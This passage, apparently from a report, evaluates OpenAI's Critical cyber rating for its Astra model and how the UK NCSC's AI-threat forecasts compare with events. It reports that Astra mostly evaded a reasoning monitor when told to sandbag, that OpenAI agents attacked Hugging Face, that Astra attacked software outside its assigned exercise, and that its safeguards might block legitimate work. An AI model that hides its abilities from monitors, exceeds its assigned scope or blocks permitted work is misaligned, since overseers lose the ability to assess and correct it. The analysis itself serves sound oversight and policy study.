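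In September, OpenAI had less evidence for the second condition, which concerns new attack strategies. The most relevant evidence came from Irregular's long attack scenarios, but the published results don't show that the targets were hardened or the strategies new. AISI later provided better evidence when it reported the Zero Energy results and supported the Critical rating.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the finding more simply, saying that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This description leaves out "critical" and "all severity levels", and it fits the September evidence better than the formal definition does. Treating Astra as Critical was clearly reasonable, since the definition requires only one of the two conditions and underestimating the model would be worse than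 overestimating it. But the evidence published at the time did not quite support saying that Astra "meets" the definition.

### Paused work

OpenAI paused work several times that summer, for two reasons. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Separately, in August, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that lacked the stricter controls, because the model might be Critical. OpenAI said the pauses had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

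Monitoring accounts for much of the expense. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored.

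Monitoring that responds within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt even the quickest run on Zero Energy, which took more than five hours, but it would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting records or publishing malicious code, which takes minutes. The monitoring therefore works best against long attacks, and OpenAI still relies on isolation and the model's own behaviour to prevent quick ones.

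It is unclear whether these pauses amount to the halt in development that the framework requires. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing of Astra in August, when a Critical rating was possible but not yet official. By the time it made the rating official, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework, but two weeks later it classified Astra under the 2025 definitions. It explained Astra's safeguards in detail but did not first write the general standard it had expected to write.

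OpenAI has since gone further, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and reviews them before each new stage of use. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

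### Who may use the cyber features

OpenAI gives different users different amounts of access to Astra's hacking skills. Ordinary users get a version that refuses harmful requests, and a second system checks their conversations and blocks dangerous answers. If an account looks risky, the model also refuses many requests that could serve either attack or defence. Vetted defenders can apply for a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue. At launch, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to expand access to Daybreak Blue afterwards.

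When a user asks for a sample exploit to prove that a flaw is real, Astra completes 2.4% of the tasks in OpenAI's evaluation with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks, the figure rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced cyber requests in a separate test.

This arrangement is a practical answer to the dual-use problem, because a hospital's security team needs to know which of its flaws an attacker could exploit. It also makes defenders' accounts worth stealing, since a login for Daybreak Blue would unlock most of what the safeguards block for everyone else. Criminals already trade in stolen logins. OpenAI plans for compromised accounts and requires individual users of the service to turn on stronger login protection.

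The restrictions also hinder defenders who haven't been vetted. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

### Vague wording

OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant", "many" or "novel". An AI that could complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network with no defenders, could count as High or not, depending on whether such a network is "reasonably hardened". Irregular and OpenAI seem to disagree about what kind of network counts as "hardened".

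In the Astra system card, the company gives a pass mark for most of its biology tests, such as a score of 0.60 for predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, but it gives none for its cyber tests. Readers can see that Astra did far better on the cyber tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not what score would have put it at the Critical level.

OpenAI argues that a decision like this needs an overall judgement, because any single test may be flawed. Recent history supports this, since by September 2026 the company had retired both tests it used to assess High cyber capability. Models had become too good at them, so a pass mark from 2025 would have been useless. Vague wording can also make a company more cautious, if it treats doubtful cases as meeting the threshold. But OpenAI could say roughly how many systems count as "many", or what protections make one "hardened", without tying itself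 to a particular benchmark.

The standard for safeguards is even vaguer and probably matters more. OpenAI may release a Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't define how small that risk must be. People who fully agree on what Astra can do could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI should have released it.

### Companies judging their own models

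OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without the group. They also want to sell the model. The board committee can overrule them, but it is also part of OpenAI.

In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders responsible for cyber, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. Constantin argued that no single team could now see all the risks together, but published the article before anyone had asked OpenAI for comment. The reorganisation may have made little difference, but outsiders have no good way to check.

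The Critical rating is weak evidence of bias, because OpenAI gave its own product the worst rating available and accepted delays as a result. A company under commercial pressure is more likely to overrate its safeguards. Outside testing helped to some extent. Four private firms tried to get round Astra's restrictions and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, which it says it has dealt with. AISI then showed that Astra would attack software outside its assigned exercise, a problem OpenAI had not found in its own tests.

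Outside testers depend on the company for access and time. OpenAI promises independent evaluation only if it decides a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. AISI had too little time with Astra to finish testing how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning during long tasks. No outside tester can stop a release, and the public sees only a summary of OpenAI's report on its safeguards.

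A more basic difficulty is that models may learn to hide what they can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test and avoid getting caught, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning detected this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly every time for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this, though it saw no such concealment when it didn't ask for it. Concealment could only make a model look weaker than it is, so it would not undermine the Critical rating. But it would make lower ratings less trustworthy, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High for AI self-improvement.

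### Warning or advertisement?

When a company warns that its model is dangerous, it also tells customers how capable the model is. Blockchain News called the first High rating a "milestone" and a sign of the model's strength in cyber defence. OpenAI has also tended to announce products alongside its warnings. In December it promoted Aardvark, its tool for finding flaws, and in February it offered $10 million in credits for using its models. The Critical announcement came two days before the release of the model it described.

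OpenAI said in August that it had disclosed the possible Critical rating to alert the public and security experts to a potential shift in capabilities. It had a reasonable case for this, because defenders need time to prepare. The timing of the announcements is inconclusive, since a company has to explain a model's risks at about the time it releases the model.

The delays are better evidence that OpenAI meant what it said. OpenAI could have advertised itself without pausing its largest training run, spending a fifth more on computing or withholding a finished model, although it is the only source for most of these details. Some of the publicity was also unflattering. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its safety rules were outdated and was rewriting all of them. That overstated the announcement,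 in which OpenAI promised to build on its existing framework.

Independent tests can at least show whether a model has the abilities its developer claims. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cyber skills, which drew a great deal of attention to the model. AISI confirmed that those skills were exceptional, but soon found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released without that restriction, was about as good at hacking. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, which is effectively a tie because there were so few tasks.

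## What national cyber agencies have told the public

National cyber agencies don't sell AI models, so their warnings are harder to mistake for advertising, though they do have budgets to protect. Britain's NCSC has published forecasts about AI since January 2024 and gives a rough probability for most of them, so they are the easiest to check against events.

### What "highly likely" means

The NCSC describes likelihood in its assessments using terms from the probability yardstick, a scale that analysts across British intelligence share. Each term stands for a range of probabilities.

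| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

A "realistic possibility" here means slightly less than an even chance, and "unlikely" means a chance of about three in ten.

In May 2025 the NCSC called roughly nine developments "highly likely". If the agency judged the odds correctly, one or two of them should still fail to happen, so one failed forecast is little evidence that its judgment was poor.

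The yardstick also doesn't show how large an effect will be. The NCSC judged in 2025 that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of an intrusion "more effective and efficient". That would be true whether AI saved each attacker ten minutes or doubled the number of victims, so the forecast doesn't help a hospital decide how much to spend on security.

The agencies' probability terms tend to change when others repeat them. In November 2026 the NCSC wrote that attackers were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). The trade body techUK wrote "likely" in its summary, *NCSC Annual Review*, which lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. The Straits Times overstated the probability with a headline that Britain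 "must expect" an AI-powered attack.

### January 2024: mostly better phishing

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the following two years, by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. It also rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. From lowest to highest, the ratings were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

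| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers and criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
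| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

These ratings matched what chatbots could do at the time. A chatbot could write a convincing email without spelling mistakes, or summarise stolen files to help a criminal find the valuable ones sooner. Moving through a network still depended on human expertise. The NCSC thought sophisticated uses would need good training data, such as a large collection of malware, which perhaps only a few states had. It assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI, and warned that one could change its view of malware and zero-days.

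The NCSC's two-year forecast period ended in January 2026. The agency had called advanced uses unlikely before 2025, which fits the public record. Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the espionage campaign run largely by Claude, in September 2025.

The reasoning about training data has held up less well. The group behind GTG-1002 built its framework around a commercial programming agent, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of zero-days in 2026, was a general-purpose model. The NCSC had partly allowed for this, judging it a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

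The forecast about phishing is harder to judge. AI very probably made phishing emails more convincing, but in Mandiant's 2025 investigations intruders were about five times as likely to start with an exploit as with a phishing email. So either the improvement was small or other ways of getting in were still more attractive. A forecast that AI will help most at one stage doesn't imply that attackers will rely on that stage more.

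### May 2025: finding and exploiting flaws

The NCSC changed its main concern from phishing to vulnerability research in its second assessment. It also dropped its assumption that there would be no breakthrough, and warned that "technical surprise is likely".

The later assessment also warned that attackers could get in through an organisation's own AI systems, a danger outside the scope of the first. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and an AI assistant that reads it may follow them. The more access the assistant has to company systems, the more the attacker gains. The NCSC thought attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems in this way, and that developers racing to release models might neglect security.

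Several judgements in this assessment can already be compared with events, although most of them run to 2027.

| Judgement | Odds given | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools will give more kinds of attacker access to AI-enabled intrusion | Highly likely | State groups and criminals both use ARTEX, the free attack framework, but it is unclear how much novices have gained |
| Skilled criminals will get round safeguards and sell AI tools as a service | Highly likely | Partly right. Illegal resellers offer access to models, but ARTEX is free and works with open models that put up little resistance |
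| The most significant development will come from finding and exploiting flaws | Highly likely | Supported by Mythos Preview and the PHP flaws, but less so by the attacks reported to the NCSC |
| There will be a technical surprise | Likely | AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and two did |

The third judgement shows that what AI can do may differ from what attackers use it for. AI's most impressive results have been in finding flaws, as the NCSC expected. But UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which retells a TechCrunch article, reports that in the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026, the tools looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords, without relying on new memory bugs or even known, unpatched vulnerabilities. Some of these attacks fall under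 the NCSC's definition of vulnerability research, which includes flaws in configuration, but guessing a password isn't vulnerability research.

### Fully automated attacks

Later evidence most strongly challenges the NCSC's judgement about whole intrusions. In May 2025 the NCSC called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely up to 2027, and said skilled attackers would need to remain involved. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in all 12 of its runs.

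The test comes close to refuting the forecast if the NCSC meant that nobody would build a system capable of developing an attack. But the remark about skilled attackers suggests that the NCSC meant attacks that real attackers would carry out, and a test can't show that those have happened. A real attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards, the network's outer defences and anyone monitoring the network. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results are not evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team".

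No known attack by criminals or states has been both fully automated and advanced. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved the important steps. ARTEX can automate most of an attack, but its users have mostly exploited easy weaknesses, so those attacks were not very advanced.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better counterexample, because OpenAI agents attacked a real company without any skilled attacker directing them. But the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers and largely used an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, so a criminal could not have done the same thing at the time. The incident shows that the technology arrived sooner than the NCSC thought probable, but it does not show that attackers have it.

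If the event that the NCSC called "unlikely" happened, that would be only weak evidence against its analysts, because the term means a 25–35% chance. Suppose the NCSC had put the probability at 30% and a rival agency had put it at 65%. The event happening would favour the rival's estimate by only about two to one. A bank or power company would have made a more serious mistake if it had read "unlikely" as permission to ignore the possibility, since few would ignore a 30% chance of fire.

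### A joint warning from five countries

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. In *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya described the statement as rare. The agencies warned that advanced models were likely to increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months. They expected AI to change both attack and defence quickly.

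The NCSC's first two assessments covered about two years ahead, but now five governments were talking about months. They were probably right, because the NCSC began to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in September. But they had given no figure or date, so it's hard to say what would have proved them wrong.

The agencies also told company leaders that cyber risk was their responsibility and not just a technical matter. A security team can report that a server is too old to patch, but usually can't decide to replace it.

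Individual agencies in the alliance emphasise different things. New Zealand's NCSC starts with software flaws, warning that attackers will be able to exploit newly found ones at greater speed and scale than ever before. In their notices about ARTEX, the FBI stressed how AI helps people with little expertise, while CISA stressed that attackers' techniques had not changed. These differences probably reflect the agencies' jobs more than any disagreement about the facts, since investigators want to know who can now commit a crime and defenders want to know whether existing precautions still work.

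### November 2026: forecasts to 2028

The NCSC published its 2026 annual review on 3 November, along with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its third assessment of AI. In the review, the agency judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

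The forecast that received the most attention, about ransomware and critical infrastructure, is less dramatic than it sounds. AI-powered malware already existed in 2025, when the Russian program LameHug got its commands from a language model. The forecast would come true if a gang used something similar against a single water company, even if the water supply was not interrupted. IBTimes UK also points out that the forecast is not evidence that such an attack has already happened.

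The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028. Some of them have already started, so the forecast is mainly about how common such operations will become. Vapor Panda, a Chinese group, used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike in ITPro.

According to The Next Web, the NCSC considers China the most sophisticated threat to Britain and the best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, and thinks it highly likely that China intends to do so. The NCSC calls Russia the most audacious threat. The review describes an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's FSB security service. The NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. Nothing in that account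 involves AI, so it supports the NCSC's view of Russia's intentions but not its view of AI.

### Old weaknesses

Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, presented the review in a speech. He warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", but said that this was not because AI had invented new ways to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, he blamed organisations for doing "tech on the cheap" by keeping old systems running for one more year, buying services on price alone and giving staff more access than they needed. Attackers, he said, could now find and exploit the resulting weaknesses on a much larger scale.

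If Horne is right, the familiar precautions should still work, and there is some evidence that they do. The NCSC (2024) reported that businesses with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference may be because careful businesses are more likely to get certified, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

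In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited an application open to the internet, sent phishing messages, misused a valid account or exploited a remote-access service. This supports Horne less than it seems to, because the categories describe how an attacker got in, not how old the weakness was. The first category would include both an attack that used a new zero-day in a web application and one that used a flaw the owner had left unpatched for five years.

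Horne gave the PHP flaws as the best recent example of his point. They partly fit it, because PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness for two years. But website owners who had installed every available update were still vulnerable until the fix came out. Better maintenance would have helped them recover quickly, though it could not have protected them before then.

The NCSC has something to gain from public concern, which is a reason to be wary of its warnings. Ten days before the speech, the government had announced £70 million for a centre to monitor vulnerabilities, £40 million for a unit to deal with uncontrolled AI agents, and a new AI security centre in Manchester for the NCSC to run. But the NCSC also keeps telling people that their real problem is old computers, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted money for AI.

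### Two warnings in a week

On 24 November the NCSC published advice on attacks that use frameworks like ARTEX. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already had. Attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, because attackers could combine a free framework with a cheap open model or with illegally resold access to a closed one. Some of the attacks had broken into organisations or disrupted their services.

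Some of the advice takes advantage of how agents work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends planting honeytokens, which are fake credentials or files that no legitimate user would touch. An agent that tries one reveals its presence and wastes some of its limited attempts. A patient human intruder might avoid honeytokens, but an agent that tries everything is more likely to trigger them. The NCSC also suggests limiting how many requests an account can make and removing any details from error messages that could help an agent plan its next step.

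A week later, on 1 December, after AISI's tests on Zero Energy, Haigh published the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The "major step change" was in what the best closed models could do in a test with their safeguards off. This is consistent with the first warning's "no new capability", which was about what attackers were using that autumn, mostly cheap models and simple weaknesses.

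KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) quotes the NCSC's main judgement, that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. The networks most at risk were those that did not meet Cyber Essentials or the stricter Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC recommends for critical infrastructure. The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable.

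This wording is much vaguer than that of the formal assessments. "Possible" isn't on the yardstick, and "a proportion" could mean 2% of networks or 60%. The vagueness is understandable, because AISI had tested the models on one hardened network and nobody knows how many real networks the models could take over. But the judgement gives a company little idea of its own risk, and later evidence couldn't easily prove it wrong.

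The NCSC's other December forecast is easier to check. The agency expects open-weight models with comparable cyber skills to arrive, probably during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open models trail the frontier by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so that lag points to March to May 2027, and the NCSC's forecast allows for some delay. The agency will have been wrong on an important point if no such model has appeared by the end of 2027.

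The NCSC also said that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, which would include its own assessment of May 2025, was now likely to be out of date.

### What 1,831 reports can show

In its first assessment, the NCSC said that an increase in the number, complexity and impact of cyber operations would be a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. Incident counts, such as the 1,831 reports and 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, should reveal at least an increase in number.

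These counts do not record whether the attackers used AI, and they change for other reasons. In May 2025, City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reported that nationally significant attacks had more than doubled in a year. Attackers had just hit the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. The rise alone does not prove that AI was responsible, and the later count of 80 is no higher than the almost 90 reported for 2024. It's more plausible that the number depends heavily on what a few gangs do and on what the agency decides to count as nationally significant.

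The number of attacks also varies by chance. If nationally significant attacks happen independently at a steady average rate of 80 a year, the annual count will typically differ from that average by about nine, the square root of 80. Chance alone could therefore explain a fall from almost 90 to 80. AI would have to add about 25 attacks from one year to the next before the increase was clearly larger than chance variation. A smaller increase could be real and serious but hard to distinguish from chance.

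A count also gives every incident the same weight, so the number of nationally significant attacks could fall in a year when the damage rose. A single attack, on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, cost the company about £196 million directly, and the NCSC said it contributed to the UK's weak economic growth that quarter.

Different counts may not be comparable. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a lecture in which Horne warned about the pressure on essential services. Computer Weekly reports that he said the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. That would be 59% of the 337 incidents that needed the agency's support in the whole year, even though it covers only five months and part of the economy. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an incident, or the 200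 may cover a longer period.

The number of warnings the agency sends is no better as a measure of attacks. Its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise during the year, but enrolment in the service rose by 52%, according to techUK. If new members were attacked as often as existing ones, that growth alone would raise the number of alerts by 52%, with no increase in attacks.

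More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This agrees with the agency's account of a marked rise, and it is the best sign so far that AI has changed the number of attacks as well as how people carry them out.

The comparison still has two weaknesses. First, ITPro doesn't give the totals, so it could be between seven attacks and six, or between 700 and 600. Second, victims had become more likely to recognise an AI-assisted attack. The FBI published its notice about ARTEX on 13 November, and the NCSC explained how to spot agentic attacks on 24 November. Some of the increase may therefore be attacks that victims would have reported in the spring without mentioning AI.

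The annual count will soon become harder to interpret. The government's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under its rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Reports will probably rise once it takes effect, even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. To separate AI's effect from the law's, the NCSC would need to publish how many attacks involved AI, what the AI did in them and how investigators could tell.
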